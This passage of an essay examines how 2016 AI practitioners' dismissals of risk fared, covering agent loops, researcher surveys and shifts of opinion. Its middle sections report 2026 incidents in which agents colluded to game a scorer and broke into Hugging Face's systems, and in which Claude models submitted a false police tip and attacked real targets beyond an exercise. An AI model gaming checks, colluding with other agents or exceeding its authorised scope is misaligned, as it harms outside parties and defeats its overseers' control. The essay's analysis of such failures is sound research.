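| Better | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Safety checks don't appear in the program's goal. The poor program does almost as well for the designer as the ideal split of 50 and 50, which is worth 2,500, and the perfect program does worst. Russell wrote in a later essay for Edge that being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions. He complained that AI researchers treated the goal as given from outside, so that a wrong goal was not the system's fault. He wanted machines to learn what people value by watching them. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should infer that the owner likes coffee, without adopting coffee as a goal of its own.

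Russell's 2014 reply also addressed Rodney Brooks's view that the danger was centuries away. He gave the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One such mistake doesn't show how often experts are wrong about these things. But Russell thought a convincing argument for more than an infinitesimal risk was enough to justify work on the problem.

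The two sides were often arguing about different things. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from a research institute that had long warned about advanced AI, praised Brooks for dispelling myths about current systems. But it found that he and the philosopher John Searle barely touched on the ideas of Bostrom, Russell or Hawking. It suggested this was because people whose day job is testing software that finds the edges of objects in pictures are tempted to see anyone worried about AI as a naive technophobe.

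In 2020 Russell called language models "randomized parrots", close to the phrase that Bender and colleagues made famous a year later. This was consistent with his warning, which concerned how well a machine pursues its goal and whether that goal is right. Neither depends on whether the machine understands language. If anything, a machine that doesn't grasp what people mean is more likely to follow an instruction in a way they would hate.

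### How a text predictor becomes an agent

In 2016 nobody would have pointed to a language model as an example of a machine pursuing goals. By itself, a language model only continues a text. Developers turn it into an agent, which takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one, by running it in a loop:

1. Someone writes a goal at the start of the text, such as finding out why a program crashes and fixing it. The text also lists tools that the model can use, such as a web browser.
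2. The model continues the text. Part of what it writes is a request to use one of the tools, in a fixed format.
3. An ordinary program recognises the request, carries it out and adds the result to the text.
4. The model runs again on the longer text, and the cycle repeats until it writes that it has finished or reaches a limit.

If T is the text so far, each round replaces it with

T + request + result

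The request comes from the model and the result from the outside world. The model's parameters don't change during this process. The goal persists because it stays in the text, along with a record of everything that has failed so far.

Gutierrez thought a killer car would need impromptu programming, which is now a large part of what people use agents for. The code that runs an agent's loop stays exactly as the engineers wrote it, so in that sense the agent never departs from its programming. But its plan is in the text the model generates, which no engineer wrote.

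A model trained only to predict text tends to make a poor agent, partly because giving up is a plausible way for a text to continue. Developers therefore also train it by reward, as they do with mathematical problems, but on completed tasks. Suppose that each new approach to a task has a one in ten chance of working. An agent that stops after the first attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and one that tries up to twenty approaches succeeds

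1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

of the time. Training therefore favours persistence, even if nobody ever tells the model to persist. It also favours any approach that passes the final check, including a forbidden one, unless the developers notice and penalise it. If a task is impossible, cheating is the only approach that can ever earn the reward.

*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) uses the term "delegated discretion" for an agent's freedom to choose how to reach a goal that a person has set. Claim (d) looks most doubtful when it comes to the agent's choice of method, because someone can set a harmless goal and the agent can choose a harmful way to reach it.

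### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could break into computer systems. Several hundred of the agents went outside the scope of the test and broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could exchange messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used an improvised message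 board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they got the answers, so they tried to find out how the scoring worked in order to fool it. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack spread soon joined it.

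Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because it seemed useful to the group's research on cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so that the others could learn something. This is hard to explain if each agent was only trying to maximise its own score, although other agents recruited some volunteers by pointing out that the volunteers' scores were already lost.

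The agents targeted the scorer more than the people running the test. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary with the same title, reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. He also notes that most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model that the investigators describe as highly persistent, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5%.

The three researchers spent only six days in total at OpenAI, relied on about 1,300 transcripts that the company gave them, and agreed not to assess its safeguards. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. However, they took no payment, and they wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. Their account of the agents' motives also depends on what the agents wrote while reasoning. A model's description of its own reasoning can be wrong, as Claude's description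 of how it does addition was, but these agents' behaviour over several days fits the motive they gave.

Gutierrez's 2016 article quotes Sam Altman, whose new venture OpenAI was then in the news, about programs that break into computers far better than any human. Altman said this was "already happening today", and Gutierrez presented the remark as a sensible alternative to fears of computers taking over. Neither suggested that such a program might choose its own target.

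### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's models have also done things that nobody asked for. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but judged that the cases had minimal impact.

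According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a page with a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone "matching the description" in the area, though the page contained no description. The police's system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

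Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Russell's warning about the variables left out of a goal also applies to lists of prohibitions, because the people who write them can only forbid what they have thought of. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is sure that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

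More serious cases came from tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the British government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately switched on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

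One possible excuse is that the model mistook the real world for part of the simulation. Anthropic tested this in a September assessment of similar incidents by editing the transcript of one to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow. In those incidents, Claude kept working on the exercise it had been given, never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done, and in some cases tried to stop. Anthropic had an interest in judging its own product mildly, but it published the transcript it had tested so that others could check the analysis.

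### The case for an ordinary engineering failure

In these reports, people wrote the tasks, provided the tools and left open the connections that the agents used. Nothing in the reports suggests that a program became conscious. Many scholars think that the human role is the main lesson, and that dramatic language obscures it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the OpenAI incident as the rise and fall of "secret AI civilizations". Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprinted a complaint by the consciousness researcher Anil Seth that Patel's language was dangerously misleading. Seth agreed that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things", and took this as a reason to test and isolate them much better.

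The choice of words could also affect who is held responsible. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigations focused on the models' behaviour may end up helping OpenAI defend itself. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the incident, and Nguyen and colleagues wanted them to examine how the company had designed the test and what its managers had decided.

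Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have developed the most detailed version of this defence. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that people should think of AI as a technology that can change the world, as electricity and the internet did, and not as something like a separate species. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies this view to the events of the summer. Kapoor and Narayanan see those events mainly as security failures, and argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. They want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in controlling agents, which they expect to help more than further work on aligning them.

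Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly abilities could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They think that controlling agents is not a solved problem and that it will get harder as the agents improve. Their position differs greatly from that of the practitioners in 2016, who mostly saw nothing to control.

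Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, offer a more philosophical defence. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) calls language models "plot extenders", which continue a story that the earlier text has started. People whose plans keep failing can step back and ask whether the plan makes sense. The essay argues that a language model can't do this, and that giving it tools or a body doesn't by itself change that. It therefore attributes what looks like rebellion to a limit on how general the model's intelligence is.

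This is a plausible description of agents that kept trying to fool a scorer because their tasks were impossible. But the damage to Hugging Face is the same whether a system broke in by extending the plot of a break-in or because it meant to. It is also unclear what evidence would count against the description. Anthropic's models sometimes tried to stop, which looks a little like stepping back, but someone could always reply that stopping is another familiar plot.

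Before these incidents, Richard Loosemore, of Wells College, argued that disaster scenarios about machines programmed to be friendly were logically incoherent. He thought a truly intelligent machine would immediately detect the contradiction in its design and change itself to become safe. The agents at OpenAI were not the general intelligences he had in mind, so they don't refute him. But they recognised that the attack was wrong and then joined it, which is a reason to doubt that noticing a problem is enough to make a machine stop.

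### How much of the 2016 prediction survives

The defence fully supports one part of the practitioners' claim, since there is no evidence that these systems became conscious or turned on people out of malice. Russell had never predicted that they would, so this part was correct but didn't answer him.

Etzioni's point that intelligence and autonomy are different has also held up, but it was reassuring only as long as nobody wanted to combine them. Companies now routinely do, because a program that finishes a job by itself is worth more to customers than one that has to stop for input at every step.

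The claim that harm must come from a person can mean that a person is responsible for the harm or that a person chose it. The first meaning is compatible with everything that happened in 2026. The second is false of the break-in, because no one at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. In many places, the law makes owners pay when their dog bites someone, because a dog can bite without being told to. Similarly, the proposal to make companies liable for their agents makes most sense if agents can do things the companies didn't choose.

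The claim that people supplied the goals is also only partly true. OpenAI set the tasks, but nobody asked the agents to help one another cheat. In deliberately constructed tests, Anthropic researchers have found models acting against a user's instructions on motivations of their own, such as protecting another model or influencing the result of an evaluation. The company says it has since made substantial progress against such behaviour in an earlier set of tests, which involved blackmail. The source of these tendencies is still unclear. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether rewards in particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If they did, people would have supplied the goal only by choosing the reward, without knowing what behaviour it would reinforce.

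The remaining disagreement is about scale. Kapoor and Narayanan find it encouraging that the agents' behaviour was discovered while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, since this gives companies and governments time to respond. One of the three investigators agrees in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that the incident was a warning, but adds that it "might be the last one we get".

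## Did practitioners change their minds?

Practitioners who argued in public that machine learning was only curve fitting wrote articles or gave interviews because they objected to what Hawking and Musk were saying. Colleagues who were worried or had no opinion had less reason to speak publicly, so surveys are a better guide to how common the dismissal was, and Oren Etzioni ran one.

### What researchers said in 2016

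In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) anonymously surveyed 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. It gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) answered. None expected it within 10 years, while 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% "never".

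Etzioni published these results under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. He had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that anyone who chose a later date was unconcerned. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". Dafoe and Russell pointed out that, by the same reasoning, people should ignore climate change, and that the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

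*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the earlier survey that Etzioni was disputing. The median respondent gave machines an even chance of reaching a high level of intelligence by 2040 to 2050. Dafoe and Russell report that among the most cited AI researchers surveyed, more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. But only 29 of the 100 people in that group replied, so this is weak evidence about the field. In a response to Dafoe and Russell, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stood by his data, and said that he, Dafoe and Russell all agreed the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

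*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger survey from the same spring. The survey went to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. It quoted part of Russell's reply to Jaron Lanier, about machines that pursue a badly specified goal, and asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem, which Etzioni had not asked.

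| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% |
| Not an important problem | 19% |
| A moderately important problem | 31% |
| An important problem | 34% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% |

In 2016, 70% of these researchers thought Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance, although Gutierrez had claimed in January that nobody deeply involved in machine learning supported the warnings. Only about one in nine dismissed the problem outright, but 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

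### Practitioners who disagreed at the time

Both Etzioni and Bostrom signed the open letter of January 2015, so a signature on it is weak evidence that the signer was worried. Individual statements are more informative. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) records three researchers describing machine learning in almost the same words as people who dismissed it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, spoke to them that March and April. Olah had worked at Google, Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford, and Amodei worked on speech recognition at Baidu, where Andrew Ng led the AI research. According to the notes, machine learning generally means designing an algorithm to make predictions from data, often just labels, and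 training a neural network is "somewhat analogous to running a linear regression".

Kosko would have agreed with all of that, but the three also listed work that machines might take over, including routine mathematics and program synthesis (writing code from examples, constraints or a rough outline). They thought that getting a network to learn general rules, such as laws of physics, might become important once the easier gains from labelled data had run out. They said industry might neglect some goals, including reducing the possible risks of AI, and thought it more important for the field to consider its effects on society than to speed up.

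Open Philanthropy chose these three partly because it already knew them (Amodei and Steinhardt were its scientific advisers), so they aren't a representative sample of the profession. They also gave no dates for automating mathematics or programming. But they show that someone could know the methods in detail, describe them as modestly as any sceptic did, and still expect them to achieve a great deal. Amodei and Olah later helped to found Anthropic.

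### How far opinion has moved

Later surveys repeated the question of when machines will outperform people. The table gives the date by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance of this happening. The definitions vary, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Survey | When it was carried out | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | Late 2019 | 2060 |
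| Second survey by Grace's team | 2022 | 2060 |
| Third survey by Grace's team | Autumn 2023 | 2047 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | April and May 2026 | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

Practitioners' views hardly changed before ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed some of the researchers who had answered in 2016 and found that their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, a difference small enough to be chance in such a small group. The forecast then moved 13 years closer in little more than one year, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers.

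Opinions about danger changed less. The share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. The share who chose the top two answers about Russell's problem rose from 39% to 54%, although the two reports label those answers slightly differently. But the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both years. In 2023, 55% still said people's concerns about future AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

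Researchers who study language were evenly divided over the stochastic parrot argument shortly before ChatGPT appeared. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked 327 active researchers whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Among those who took a side, 51% agreed. The figure rose to 67% for models that also had images or other data, which fits the exception Bender and Koller had made for such models. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined, so some of the disagreement may be about the word. Their sample was only about 5% of the people they wanted to reach, and it leaned towards Americans and Twitter users. The lean towards Americans matters because 61% of US respondents agreed, compared with 31% of those in Europe.

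In March 2025 AAAI published a survey of 475 people, most of them AI researchers. 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or surpasses human thinking, according to TechSpot. Two-thirds worked in universities, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Someone can hold this view and still think that present systems understand language or are dangerous. The view is also hard to test, because developers have been adding new methods, such as training by reward, while scaling up the old ones.

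The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and others for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 between summer 2025 and spring 2026, on a scale where 8 means an impact like electricity's. These ratings predate the mathematical results of the autumn.

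### People who changed their minds

Yoshua Bengio changed his mind most clearly. In January 2016 he told Knight that machines were "still so stupid" and that he used to think the field should be called artificial stupidity. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. That July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years. He revised his estimate because systems such as ChatGPT were unexpectedly capable. They showed the kind of ability he had asked for in 2016, when he wanted a machine that could read a paragraph and answer any reasonable question about it.

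Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and he gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then combine what they have learned by sharing changes to their parameters, which people can't do with their brains. Second, language models know far more facts than any person but have perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, so backpropagation might be a better way of learning than the brain's. That comparison favours the network on storage, but people still learn from far less data than the trillions of words used to train a language model.

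The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter criticized these systems but did not build them. In June 2022 he described in The Economist how GPT-3 had answered nonsense questions as if they made sense. When asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. A year later he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, and that AI might soon be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He had expected such abilities to take centuries, and had not thought that a network that passes signals in only one direction could have them. He still disliked the models' prose, and complained that summer about a lifeless essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice.

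François Chollet changed his assessment because of a test he had set in advance. In 2019 he published ARC, a collection of puzzles, each with its own rule, to measure how well a system handles something new. Language models did badly on it for years. When OpenAI's o3 reached the level of ordinary people in December 2024, Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough but said it was not AGI. He then released a harder version of the test.

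Etzioni also listed warning signs in a later essay, which the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises. They included machines that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, such as working out what "it" refers to in an ambiguous sentence. He thought that by the time a machine passed the full test, in which it has to pass for a person in conversation, it would be too late for a warning. Language models now do well on the ambiguous sentences. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people choosing between GPT-4.5 and a real person after five-minute chats took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Some of Etzioni's warning signs have therefore appeared, although a five-minute chat is a fairly easy version of the full test.

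The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, wrote in a review of 2025 that almost everybody had finally stopped calling language models stochastic parrots. That was an exaggeration, since Bender defended the phrase the following May. Antirez also accused some researchers of saving face by claiming that models which reason step by step are a different kind of system from the ones they had dismissed, when these models still produce one token after another. He is right about the architecture. But training by reward was a real change, as he recognises elsewhere in the review, and researchers who changed their minds because of it may have done so honestly.

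### People who did not

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has not joined them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that he puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero. LeCun argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, which he thinks requires systems that learn how the physical world works, for example from video. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company to build such systems.

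Some of his arguments for this view have not held up. In January 2022 he gave the example of an object on a table. If someone pushes the table, the object moves with it, but LeCun thought that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Chatbots were soon answering the question correctly. He also argued that long answers must go wrong. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then

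probability that n tokens are correct = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The calculation is right if no mistake can ever be undone. Anthropic's model produced 14 million tokens on its way to the core of an algorithm for 3-SAT. If each token had only a one in a million chance of ruining the whole attempt, the chance of success would have been less than one in a million. Models must therefore be able to notice mistakes and recover from them. None of this refutes LeCun's view that other designs would learn about the physical world more efficiently.

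Andrew Ng said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. After talking to Hinton and others in 2023, he said he still didn't see how AI could cause human extinction. He also suggested some large companies were promoting this fear to get rules that would burden smaller competitors.

Gary Marcus still argues, as he did in 2018, that deep learning needs to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. In 2025 he argued that he had been vindicated, because newer models did better when they could write and run code. He is partly right, since a proof checker such as Lean is the kind of symbolic system he had in mind. But the checker only verifies a proof, and a neural network has to find it. Marcus also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems, so his doubts about the technology did not lead him to think it was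 safe.

Bender has changed her position the least. She still holds that language models manipulate form without understanding, and she regards talk of machines taking over as a distraction from the harm companies do now.

### Why so many expected too little

Researchers badly misjudged progress in mathematics. In 2016 the median researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey expected it to take almost 34 years, until about 2050, for a machine to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition for American and Canadian students. DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student had scored 90. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected it to take 27 years for a machine to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports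 that its expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, who guided the search, credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. Because a person guided the work, the proof fits the panel's question about substantial help better than the 2023 question about a machine solving the problem.

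Practitioners sometimes overestimated progress too. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, which was too early. A general lack of imagination therefore can't fully explain their mistakes.

**Projecting from current methods** is the explanation with the most evidence. When Bengio answered a question about self-improving AI in 2016, he was explicitly talking about how people built AI "these days". The surveys also fit this explanation, since forecasts barely changed for six years and then jumped after researchers had seen ChatGPT. Bengio and Hinton both say they changed their minds because of what the systems could do. Projecting from current methods would also explain forecasts that were too optimistic, if people saw early robots fold a towel and expected steady progress.

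Gutierrez mistook knowing the code for knowing what it can learn, and he made that inference in print. But this mistake is a poor explanation of what the whole profession thought. Most of the researchers in the 2016 survey knew the code and still thought Russell had found a real problem, as did Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt.

Practitioners may also have known the code but not the argument about risk. Field surveyed 111 people in 2024 or early 2025, most of them academic researchers, and found that their opinions formed two clusters, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other as an agent that may develop drives of its own. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to Russell's point that a machine with almost any goal benefits from staying on and gaining resources. The least concerned respondents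 were the least familiar with such ideas, but concern may lead people to read about the subject rather than the reverse. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship on AI safety, and only 10% of the people contacted took part. Etzioni, at least, was not new to the subject, since he and Daniel Weld had written a paper in 1994 on how to stop software agents from harming people.

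Irritation with the press was real. Bengio complained to Knight about journalists who wanted a story in which someone in a garage has an amazing idea "and then we have a breakthrough and have AI". Exaggeration could also mislead researchers about one another. Respondents to a survey by Michael and colleagues guessed that 47% of their peers believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. People who think their opponents are that extreme may argue against the extreme position and overlook a more moderate one. This link between irritation and poor judgment is only plausible, because nobody has shown that the annoyed researchers made worse forecasts than the others.

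Anyone can allege that **professional interest** shapes researchers' views, but the claim is hard to test. Bengio has said that he should have taken the risks seriously earlier and that researchers naturally want to feel good about their work, but this is evidence only about him. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 82% of academics but only 58% of people in industry thought that private firms had too much influence on the field, so opinions do vary with the employer. However, Field found only a small difference between industry and academia on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, in a sample with fewer than 20 people from industry. Professional interest can also lead people to exaggerate the risks, which Ng has accused the large companies of doing.

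People have long complained that sceptics dismiss each AI achievement as "not really intelligence". Hofstadter quoted a version of this complaint in 1979, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Etzioni's description of AlphaGo as a fancy calculator is a possible example. But it is hard to show that sceptics changed their standards, because few of them said in advance what would persuade them. Bengio and Chollet did, and both acknowledged it when machines met their criteria. Setting a harder test afterwards isn't necessarily an evasion either, since it doesn't have to mean denying what machines have already achieved.

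### What building systems qualifies someone to predict

In the 2016 survey, neither researchers' seniority nor their number of citations had a clear relationship with when they expected machines to outperform humans. If long experience with the technology revealed its limits, experienced researchers should have agreed more closely about them. Forecasts did vary with where researchers had gone to university, which nothing in the code explains. Those who had studied in Asia gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years.

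Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people by 2047. Other researchers, asked about automating every occupation, gave an even chance by 2116. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that these forecasts are unreliable.

Professional forecasters did no better on the mathematics. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, by Reynolds, reports that the median expert gave a 20.4% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave 20.5%. The rules may have lowered both figures, because a solution counted only once the Clay Mathematics Institute had accepted it, which takes at least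 two years after publication. Dan Mayland, the forecaster Reynolds interviewed, knew about the delay and still gave 40%, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said that his company might be close.

Forecasts over a year or so have done better. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on test scores but too low on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the 421 forecasters as fairly junior, and most of those with experience in AI had no more than five years of it. Experts can also underestimate progress over short periods. In spring 2026 the expert panel predicted the length of the software tasks that AI could complete four times out of five by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The median answer was 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's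 Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

Building systems teaches people how a system works, what its makers have to supply and why it fails. Brooks was right that an image classifier didn't know what a cat was, and Etzioni was right about how programs guessed on a science test. Other people could check these claims at the time. Predicting what the same methods will do with a thousand times more computing power is a different skill, and practitioners get little practice at it because they find out only years later whether they were right. Most of the researchers in 2016 accepted that Russell had found a real problem, which they could judge from his argument, but their view that it could wait was a forecast.
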